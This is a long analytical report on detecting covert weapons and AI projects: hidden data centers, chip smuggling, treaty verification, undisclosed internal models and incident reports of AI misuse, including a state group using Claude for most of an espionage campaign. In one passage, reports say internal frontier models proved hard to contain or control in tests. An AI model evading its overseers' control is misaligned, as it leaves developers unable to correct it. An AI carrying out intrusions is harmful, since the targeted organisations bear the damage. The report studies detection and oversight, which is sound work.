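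A simple calculation reproduces the basic results. Once the hiders pull ahead, detection soon drops to its floor, so each remaining year adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts. The total is 0.17 with 3.7 years left and 0.40 with 8.9 years left. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when the hiders take the lead, which the assumed growth rates determine. The larger upgrades fail against very fast AI because they raise the detectors' score only to 82, while the hiders' score can approach 120.

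Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a prediction, and acknowledge that it leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. Its most doubtful assumption is that the ability to hide a nuclear program grows as fast as AI capabilities. A language model may help with design, but the program still needs uranium, buildings and people who can keep quiet. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programs, and answer that AI is already in wide commercial use. AI also helps inspectors search images and trade records, but in the model this improves detection only in occasional steps.

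Some of Allison and Herzog's numbers are also questionable. To support their rate of attempts, they count four covert programs that outsiders have uncovered since 1991 and drop the two that began earlier, which leaves about 0.06 a year. By that rule they should also have dropped Iran's, which dates from 1987, and they left out Libya's, but correcting both errors leaves the rate unchanged. They also state that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk under very fast AI, but their own formula gives a reduction of about 6 percent.

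The model's starting point looks far too optimistic compared with the case histories. With the hiders 30 points behind, the formula gives today's detectors a better than 99.99 percent chance of catching a covert program. The model also has no detection lag, so it counts a program as detected whether outsiders discover it in its first month or after 15 years.

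## Searches and models for hidden AI projects

No treaty limits AI training yet, so there are no violations to compare with the hidden nuclear programs, which took outsiders one to 16 years to expose. Researchers have instead surveyed the data centers they can find, estimated how many AI chips smugglers have moved, and modeled how much computing capacity a determined government could hide.

A government that hides computing capacity has to conceal chips, buildings and a large supply of electricity. A well-known company that trains a model without announcing it has much less to conceal, because its data centers may already be public knowledge and only their current use is secret. Satellite images and sales records can help outsiders find the government's chips, but outsiders can learn almost nothing about the company's model from them.

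### Traces of a hidden data center

Every AI project needs chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the fast memory used with them. Researchers have matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which sets an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

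Sales records are therefore a strong guide to how much computing could be missing, but they are little help in locating it. They also become less reliable each time a chip changes hands. American rules require exporters to find out who will ultimately use a chip, but the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports gaps in enforcement. C4ADS identified some Chinese users from contracts, including a university that wanted a facial recognition server.

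A large cluster also needs a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need roughly 130 megawatts (MW), about as much as 100,000 American homes. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and networking.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW. An inspector with access to every utility's records would have a manageable list of sites to check, although it would also include some factories that use as much power. But a government hiding an AI project is unlikely to share those records.

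Power meters are more useful at sites that inspectors already know about. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026), power metering detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 96.

Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually visible from above. How much that equipment reveals depends on the size of the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with the cooling on ordinary American buildings:

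| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Similar equipment on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, which have 19% of the floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | On 43% of buildings |

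If every cluster of 10,000 chips had a cooling tower, seeing one on a small building would have a likelihood ratio of about 33. That is strong evidence if analysts already suspect the building, but it isn't enough for searching a whole country, because 30,000 of every million small buildings would have cooling towers. For a cluster of 100 chips, the ratio is only 2.3, so cooling equipment is very weak evidence.

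Analysts do better when they combine signs. *Methodology*, which describes how the research group Epoch AI surveys data centers, lists three features to look for together: external cooling, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. If each appeared on 3 percent of small buildings, independently of the others, only 27 in a million would have all three. The features are not independent, since a large hospital might have all of them, but looking for all three still narrows the search a great deal.

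Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The threshold for unhidden facilities comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

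Construction is visible earlier than heat. Free satellite images show cleared land and new buildings, and sharper commercial images show the equipment as it arrives. Cleared land is a weak sign because it could be for a warehouse. The evidence becomes stronger over the following months, so analysts have several chances to notice a large site before any of its chips are running.

Some verification proposals would also monitor where AI researchers work, since a group of specialists who stop appearing in public may have joined a secret project. They may also have joined a company that doesn't let them publish, so their disappearance is weak evidence on its own. An informant inside the project is the best source, because she can explain what the computers are for. But nobody can count on having one, and in Grimes's leak model a few dozen people could probably keep a secret for years.

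### Epoch AI's survey of data centers

Epoch AI keeps a public list of AI data centers. Its researchers usually start from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, then look for the site in satellite images. They also search local permit records. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit may give the number of generators and the owner's name.

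While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. In Mississippi, they knew only which county Amazon was building in, and recognized the site because its buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

The researchers estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment, sometimes by counting the fans. Their estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of other figures where those were available, but they had adjusted the model to fit those cases. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first estimated that the site drew 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for its size.

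Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier version, which covered 15 percent of frontier AI chips.

The list consists mostly of American sites and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also expects to miss many sites below 100 MW, and a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips uses only slightly more power than that. Permits are harder to find in some countries than in others. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Even when the researchers understand a site well, they may not know who is renting it.

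Most of the missing 54 percent is probably computing that nobody is trying to hide, so the 46 percent measures recall for ordinary data centers. Recall for hidden ones would be lower, since a government that wanted secrecy would avoid the announcements that usually start the search. Even if a hidden site were as likely to be listed as any other, its absence from the list would only cut the odds that it exists roughly in half.

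The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with official claims about two sites, one in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Company announcements and construction timelines did not always match what the images showed, so satellite imagery can provide an independent check.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see the chips but says that images can confirm construction and support rough estimates of capacity. Such evidence would be enough for a treaty inspector to request a visit, but not to prove that a site was training a forbidden model.

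### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved many of them there. This smuggling is the best evidence on how much AI computing power can cross a border without the authorities noticing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the cases in indictments and news investigations, for a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

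Two cases make up about 90 percent of that total, and neither is proven. The larger one, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, involves employees of the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of Supermicro cofounder Yih-Shyan Liaw over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China (Fortune, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages imply that most of the $2.5 billion worth did. The second case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

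To estimate the smuggling that nobody reported, Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts from the reported cases:

$$\text{total smuggled} \approx \frac{\text{alleged amount} \times \text{share of allegations that are accurate}}{\text{share of smuggling that anyone detected}}$$

If 282,000 H100-equivalents are alleged, 80 percent of them are real and the detection rate is 25 percent, the total is about 900,000. Epoch AI's median estimate by this method is lower, about 530,000, partly because Epoch also discounts the largest cases individually.

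The estimate depends most on the detection rate. At 10 percent the simple formula gives 2.3 million, and at 80 percent it gives 280,000. Nobody has measured this rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose about 25 percent, drawing on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud that put detection at 25 and 33 percent. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

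The second method estimates the size of the Chinese resale market by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges (on a logarithmic scale) are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. If 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, the total smuggled that year is about 144,000. The full model, which covers 2024 and 2025 and allows for different types of chips, gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

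Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

The two methods roughly agree, but this is only modest support because each depends on guesses about unobserved activity, and both may count some of the same chips. Other estimates are not fully independent either. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of the same model for its resale estimate.

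The range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled chips is a useful estimate of how many get past the export controls, but it doesn't help to find them. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and many buyers are presumably ordinary companies that are hiding nothing from their own government. A covert AI project could use smuggled chips, but their presence in China is weak evidence of such a project.

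Some smuggling cases do show how long discovery takes. According to the indictment, some of the Supermicro servers reached China in April and May 2025, ten or eleven months before Liaw's arrest. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment, so officials knew about the problem before the public did. Nusca (2025) reported in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* that the US government was following shipments to see whether they ended up in China.

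Fortune also describes two alleged smuggling attempts that law enforcement disrupted, one involving ten supercomputers and the other 50 Nvidia chips. Investigators can sometimes identify a smuggler and stop a delivery in time. But these were small cases, and stopping a delivery may not reveal what the buyer planned to do with the chips.

### What inspectors could do under a treaty

Countries that agreed to limit AI could let inspectors in instead of relying on satellites and smuggling cases. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts:

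- security features built into the chips, which record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

Inspectors would have to check what declared data centers are doing and whether undeclared ones exist. Devices work best on chips that inspectors already know about, while informants and spies can also reveal undeclared sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider satellite images and public records less robust supplements to the six layers.

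The methods that rely on people could start almost immediately, but their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. The technical layers could provide firmer evidence but need more research, and a government could probably evade today's versions. The six-layer design is well argued, but nobody has tried the full system, so its detection rate is unknown.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor tracking chips over relying on searches for secret data centers. They argue that such data centers may be hard to detect, and that advances in distributed training will let several sites work together as one, so inspectors might have to find many small buildings instead of one large one. They add that chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate and come from a small number of factories that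 inspectors could watch.

Inspectors would first count the existing chips, then use cameras, repeated visits or secure location reports from the chips themselves to make sure none disappeared. Visits could begin as soon as governments allowed them, but reliable location reports would need better protection against tampering. The initial count is the weak point, because it would miss any chips that a government hid before the agreement.

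Teague and colleagues examined the seabed as a hiding place for data centers. One Chinese company, Highlander, already runs small commercial ones there. Heat from a working data center would probably be too diffuse for satellites to detect. Its electrical hum might be audible underwater within 5 to 20 kilometers, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

Construction would be much easier to notice. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. Most carry tracking transponders. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same failure rate, 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour, although not all of these would need a technician.

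Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding a large cluster on land would be much easier. Their main finding about timing, that monitoring works best while a site is under construction, also applies on land. A site built before monitoring began could escape it altogether.

### How much could China hide?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. A supplement estimates that, before a treaty, a Chinese diversion effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (an 80 percent confidence interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

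Alexander (2026), who contributed some writing to the scenario, describes in *Introducing Plan A* how the searchers would find the rest. Giant data centers are hard to hide, and customer records from chip designers and factories should lead to most of the other chips. He gives a single figure of 98.5 percent found and 1.5 percent hidden, which is close to the upper end of the range.

The estimate and the scenario's conclusions about it rest on several assumptions:

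- China begins diverting chips one year before the agreement and does it competently.
- The United States carries out its side of the plan competently.
- After the agreement, inspectors make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, so the hidden stock cannot grow much.
- AI progress depends heavily on computing capacity, so a small hidden project falls behind.
- The hidden project can still use any algorithms that researchers elsewhere publish.

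In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds the project. One branch of the scenario assumes a hidden project with about 500,000. If half of the world's computing goes to AI research, declared projects would have 200 times as much as that hidden project. Alexander reports that the group concluded a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

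The word "unambiguous" is important in this estimate. The United States might know of missing invoices and a suspicious building, and have a nervous informant, yet be unable to prove a violation. Such evidence would be enough to justify more inspections but perhaps not to justify abandoning the agreement. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much China could hide without raising any suspicion, which would presumably be less.

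The smuggling evidence gives some reason to think the range is too low. Subtracting the publicly alleged cases from Epoch AI's median leaves about 380,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.7 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. But smugglers moved those chips over two years or more, to many buyers, and under weaker controls than the scenario assumes. American agencies may also have unpublished evidence about some of them. And the 380,000 figure depends on Epoch AI's guess about the detection rate.

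The forecasters acknowledge that their intuitions differed and that more research could improve the estimate considerably. They expect that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring will settle whether a project as large as the one in their scenario exists, but these tools aren't yet available in the form required. They think someone would very likely discover such a project even without new technology, though they are less sure of this.

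Some critics think the danger is smaller. One argues that governments that feared AI enough to sign such an agreement might not want to cheat. Under a stricter plan that also dismantled the chip industry, the same critic puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent and expects the other side to bomb it. The hidden chips might also wear out after about five years. Another commenter replies that both governments would still be tempted to cheat despite their fear, because each would gain from being secretly a little ahead of the other.

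Other critics think even a small hidden project could be dangerous. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argues that researchers may discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another critic assumes that a human brain performs the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, which an H100 can match. On that assumption, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could in principle run more than a million human-level minds.

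The forecasters answer that their plan restricts research on algorithms while letting the world's monitored computing grow, so the hidden share becomes less important. Another reader, who largely agrees, estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. But the forecasters concede that they could not keep a newly published breakthrough from a covert project. Their estimate that the rest of the world would have 200 times as much computing as a hidden project is reassuring if the project has to outpace everyone else, but much less so if a fixed amount of computing is enough to build something dangerous.

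### Models that companies do not disclose

Every AI model is unreleased for a while, so any leading company almost certainly has one that the public has not seen. Outsiders don't know how capable it is, how the company uses it or how long the company will keep it private. Evidence about buildings and chips does little to answer these questions. Epoch AI can estimate a data center's capacity, and a power meter might distinguish training from other work, but neither measurement shows what the finished model can do.

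Much of the public evidence in 2026 came from employees. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

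Reports like this count as detection rather than forecasting, since the models already exist. They are good evidence of a gap between internal and public models but a poor measure of its size, because employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that frontier companies don't have to disclose most information about their models and AI-driven research, so they share a limited amount voluntarily or nothing at all. It recommends mostly public disclosure, with some sensitive information going only to the US government.

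California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to send a state agency regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The law also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the company deploys it, so a company may never have to publish one for a model it uses only internally. The state also depends on the company's own account of the risk.

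Whistleblowers can correct a misleading account. Scher and Thiergart expect AI companies to be more law-abiding than governments and more likely to have employees who speak out. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but developing a powerful model without announcing it is not in itself illegal. An employee who is only uneasy about a model may have less protection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues cite reports that some AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

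### Warning before a project starts

Whether any of these methods gives advance warning depends on what counts as the start of a project. Chips and buildings come before training, so an analyst who finds an undeclared site under construction has detected a project already under way, and may still have months of warning before its first training run. Epoch AI's list includes data centers still under construction, and most planned sites are due within two or three years. But an analyst cannot tell from a half-finished building which model someone will train there, or when.

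Funding can reveal a hidden AI project earlier than construction does. The OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (May 2026), an AI-generated summary of a news story, described a secret American funding package to buy chips and infrastructure for intelligence agencies. The plan became public while the agencies were still short of chips. Such news is less likely to emerge from a country without a free press, and a budget does not show where a data center is or when a training run takes place.

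Unusual chip purchases could also give early warning. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government track chip sales and that its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. If a buyer suddenly acquired 100,000 chips and could not explain where they were, that would be a good reason to investigate, even before the chips were running. But this method would miss chips diverted before tracking began.

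Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would require companies to get an authority's approval before certain training runs. A company that complied would give officials the developer's name, the planned run and a date, which is enough for a specific warning. If a company or government broke the rule, officials would still need an informant or an intercepted message to learn of the plan before anyone bought chips or cleared land.

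## Incident reports on covert misuse by organized groups

A criminal gang or spy agency may need little more than an account to misuse an AI company's model, whereas a government hiding a data center has a large building that others can find. Most of what the public knows about such misuse comes from incident reports, which investigators write after catching a case. These reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, what gave it away and sometimes how long it lasted, but not how common it is, because undetected cases go unreported. AI companies that report on their own models also have an interest in appearing vigilant.

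### Aum Shinrikyo before March 1995

In an older case, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released nerve gas on five Tokyo subway trains on 20 March 1995. They killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’*. Police and foreign investigators later reconstructed the case in detail, and it shows how much can be visible before an attack without anyone giving a warning.

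The sect was neither small nor quiet. An American staff study, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), put its membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide and its assets at more than $1 billion. Signs of trouble went back six years:

- In 1989 families told police that the sect was kidnapping and assaulting recruits.
- In June 1993 about 100 people in Tokyo complained of fumes from a building linked to the sect.
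- In September 1993 two members pleaded guilty in Australia to carrying dangerous chemicals on a plane.
- In June 1994 nerve gas killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, where three judges were due to rule in a case against the sect.
- In July 1994 a strong smell spread around the sect's compound. The sect refused to let the police in, and they took the matter no further.

Suspicion over Matsumoto first fell on a former chemical salesman, but in January 1995 an American analyst, Kyle Olson, attributed the attack to unnamed terrorists. He thought it was a dry run and that the next attack would be in the Tokyo subway. Japanese newspapers linked Aum to Matsumoto and reported traces of the gas near its compound, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*. Together, these outsiders had identified the group, the kind of attack and the place, but not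 the date. However, the Senate staff singled out Olson's forecast as the most accurate one after the attack, and they don't say how many other forecasts of terrorism in Japan were wrong.

The police had planned to search the sect's sites as early as 22 March, two days after the attack. Takashi Kakimi, who then headed the National Police Agency's criminal bureau, told Asahi Shimbun that they already suspected the sect had nerve gas and could have searched before finishing their investigation. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, learned on 18 March that a raid was likely and ordered the attack, probably to disrupt the raid. The police had partly detected the weapons program, but their preparations to search seem to have determined when the sect attacked.

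Much of the evidence was also less clear at the time than it looks now. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who represented the sect's opponents, along with his wife and baby son, but they confessed only after the subway attack. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* describes attempted attacks in 1990 that failed so completely that nobody noticed them. Police were reluctant to investigate a religious organization, and jurisdictional problems hampered them. The sect also operated in several other countries, including the United States, but a senior American law enforcement official told Senate staff that "they weren't on our radar screen."

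Even after the attack, when everyone knew which group to watch, it was hard to predict when the group would strike again. Tokyo put more than 20,000 extra police on duty on 15 April because of rumors that Asahara had predicted a disaster for that day, but nothing happened. On 5 May, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, members tried another chemical attack at one of the city's busiest stations, but it failed.

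### An espionage campaign that used Claude

An AI company can examine what users ask its models to do because the models run on computers it controls, whereas no police force could see inside Aum's laboratories. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that this access had let it catch a Chinese state-sponsored group using its AI model, Claude, for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

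Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained, then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. Its members also worked from nine to six and took weekends and a Chinese holiday off.

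Anthropic gave no start date, so nobody outside the company can calculate the detection lag. The holiday Klein mentioned may help to estimate it. If Klein meant a public holiday, the group had been at work for more than three months by mid-September 2025, because China's last public holiday before then was at the start of June.

The victims could have found the intruders themselves. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the group used ordinary hacking techniques that existing security products can detect. But a company that found an intruder would probably not have known that an AI system was doing most of the work, or that the same group was targeting about 30 organizations. Anthropic, meanwhile, could see only what the group did with Claude.

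Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have built something private. She suspects they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. If so, the operation was not really concealed, and catching it is little evidence of how well Anthropic would detect a group that was trying to hide. The hackers may instead have chosen Claude simply because it was better at the job than the alternatives.

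### Covert influence operations

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published threat reports since 2024, many of them about secret attempts to sway public opinion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, both probably from China. One produced comments in which supposed Americans blamed data centers for their rising electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its users wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them.

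The operators were apparently less careful with chatbots than with the public, and their own messages exposed them. Members of the first cluster asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that set out their goals and how they planned to keep their fake accounts active. A user in the second described the accounts it ran as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated online accounts that flood a platform with criticism. Anthropic found similar disclosures in three Iranian propaganda operations in 2026, whose members repeatedly told Claude their institutions and job titles.

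OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it banned or when they started. Related accounts on the social network X dated from late 2025, so up to about half a year may have passed before OpenAI published its findings on 10 June 2026. The delay did little harm, because most of the posts drew almost no response.

Outsiders had a better chance of detecting this operation than the espionage case because the posts were public. X suspended some related accounts without OpenAI's help. But X could not read the operators' work reports, and OpenAI could not have found the whole network from its own records. For example, one group of linked X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data, and none of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that such activity seldom stays on one platform.

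OpenAI depends on data centers and was a target of the second campaign, so it had something to gain from exposing foreign critics of data centers and of the company. But it acknowledged that people were worried about electricity prices before the campaign and that the operation does not appear to have changed opinions.

### Covert copying of AI models

Rival AI companies ran the largest operations in these reports. Developers often train a smaller model on the answers of a more capable one, a technique called distillation. This is normal when a company uses its own models, but American AI companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs.

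On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China, accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models in this way. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) summarizes the charge that the copying had continued throughout the previous year. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, about a year before this full public accusation.

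Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The activity stood out because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests, such as requests for help with data analysis, that would have been unremarkable individually. Anthropic then traced some of the requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to senior staff at Moonshot. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

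The MiniMax case comes closest to early warning, because Anthropic detected the copying before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see which abilities the company wanted. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs of copying Anthropic's models. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, nine times the February total for all three companies. Its figure for DeepSeek rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. The counts could have risen because copying grew or because Anthropic got better at recognizing it. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

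People outside these companies had only indirect evidence. In his testimony to the same House committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) points out that a DeepSeek model often identified itself as ChatGPT. The press had noticed this in December 2024, over a year before OpenAI's memo. This is weak evidence, though, because a model could pick up the habit from the many ChatGPT answers on the web.

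Mahmood also argues that Chinese models have stayed consistently about seven months behind American ones, a pattern he thinks independent research would be very unlikely to produce. But Chinese labs could also produce this pattern by reading American papers and releasing similar models a few months later. Mahmood concedes that how much the copying has sped up Chinese AI is hard to estimate.

### How long the misuse lasted

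The companies rarely state a detection lag, but Anthropic's accounts contain enough dates to put rough limits on a few.

| Case | What Anthropic disclosed | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals with a stolen access key | They used it for about three weeks | About 3 weeks, if Anthropic ended it |
| A researcher planning bird flu experiments | Several weeks of messages; discovered in May 2026 | Several weeks |
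| Russian freelancers building attack drones | Work began in mid-May 2026; banned by the end of August | At most 3.5 months |
| A writer for Russian state media in Moldova | Spread smears before a vote in September 2025; banned in December or later | At least 2 months, if he was already using Claude |
| The Chinese espionage group | Noticed in mid-September 2025; no start date | Unknown, perhaps over 3 months |

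Detection within weeks or months is quick compared with about two years for Aum's chemical weapons, which it began to develop in 1993, or a median of 8.5 years for the hidden weapons programs. An AI company has an advantage over weapons inspectors because it controls the machines on which the misuse takes place. But the lags for AI misuse, like those for the weapons programs, include only cases that have been discovered.

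### The undetected share

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking. It missed about 90 others if it caught 90% of offending accounts, or about 7,500 if it caught 10%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published an estimate of the share it catches. Borrowing a detection rate from other crimes, as Epoch AI did for chip smuggling, would give only a guess.

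Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution could help. If two methods of detection work independently, the overlap between their catches indicates how much both of them missed:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{caught by the first} \times \text{caught by the second}}{\text{caught by both}}$$

Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations. Suppose the safeguards caught 600 accounts and the investigators caught 432, including 200 that both caught. The estimated total is then 1,296, which means 36 percent went undetected. If the safeguards instead caught 500 and the investigators 382, with 50 in common, the estimated total is 3,820 and 78 percent went undetected. Anthropic could presumably count the real overlap, but has not published the figure.

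The estimate would probably still be too low, because the two methods are not independent. Investigators often start from an automated alert, and a careful group may evade both methods. An outside detector such as X would be a better second method. A company could also hire testers to imitate misuse and count how many of them it catches.

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of groups. One man in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts, and Alibaba used thousands, so 832 accounts could belong to far fewer groups. The published cases are also unusual, because Anthropic selects the most notable and novel ones. Nor does the number of bans measure precision, the share of banned users who were actually misusing Claude. The bird flu researcher and the scientists in four other biological cases lost their accounts, but Anthropic does not claim that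 they meant any harm.

The largest gap is misuse that no company could detect, because developers cannot see what people do with models they download and run on their own computers. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, from June 2025, the security expert Schneier (2025) predicted that threat reports would give only a brief view of misuse, because the people they describe would be running models locally within a year. His timing was too pessimistic, since OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August 2026, shows that covert operators were still using ChatGPT.

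But there are signs of the shift he expected. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online campaigns (which OpenAI calls "cyber special operations") emphasizes Chinese models that operators run themselves. One of the Chinese weapons researchers whom Anthropic banned was already using such a model alongside Claude. As the most careful groups switch to these models, the companies may catch a larger share of the users who remain but see less of the most serious misuse.

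### Evidence that outsiders can check

Critics of Anthropic's 2025 espionage report mostly complained that nobody could use it. Investigators of a break-in normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that others can search their own networks. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that the report left these out, so organizations could not tell whether they too were victims. A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know how often people had to step in and which tasks the AI had really sped up.

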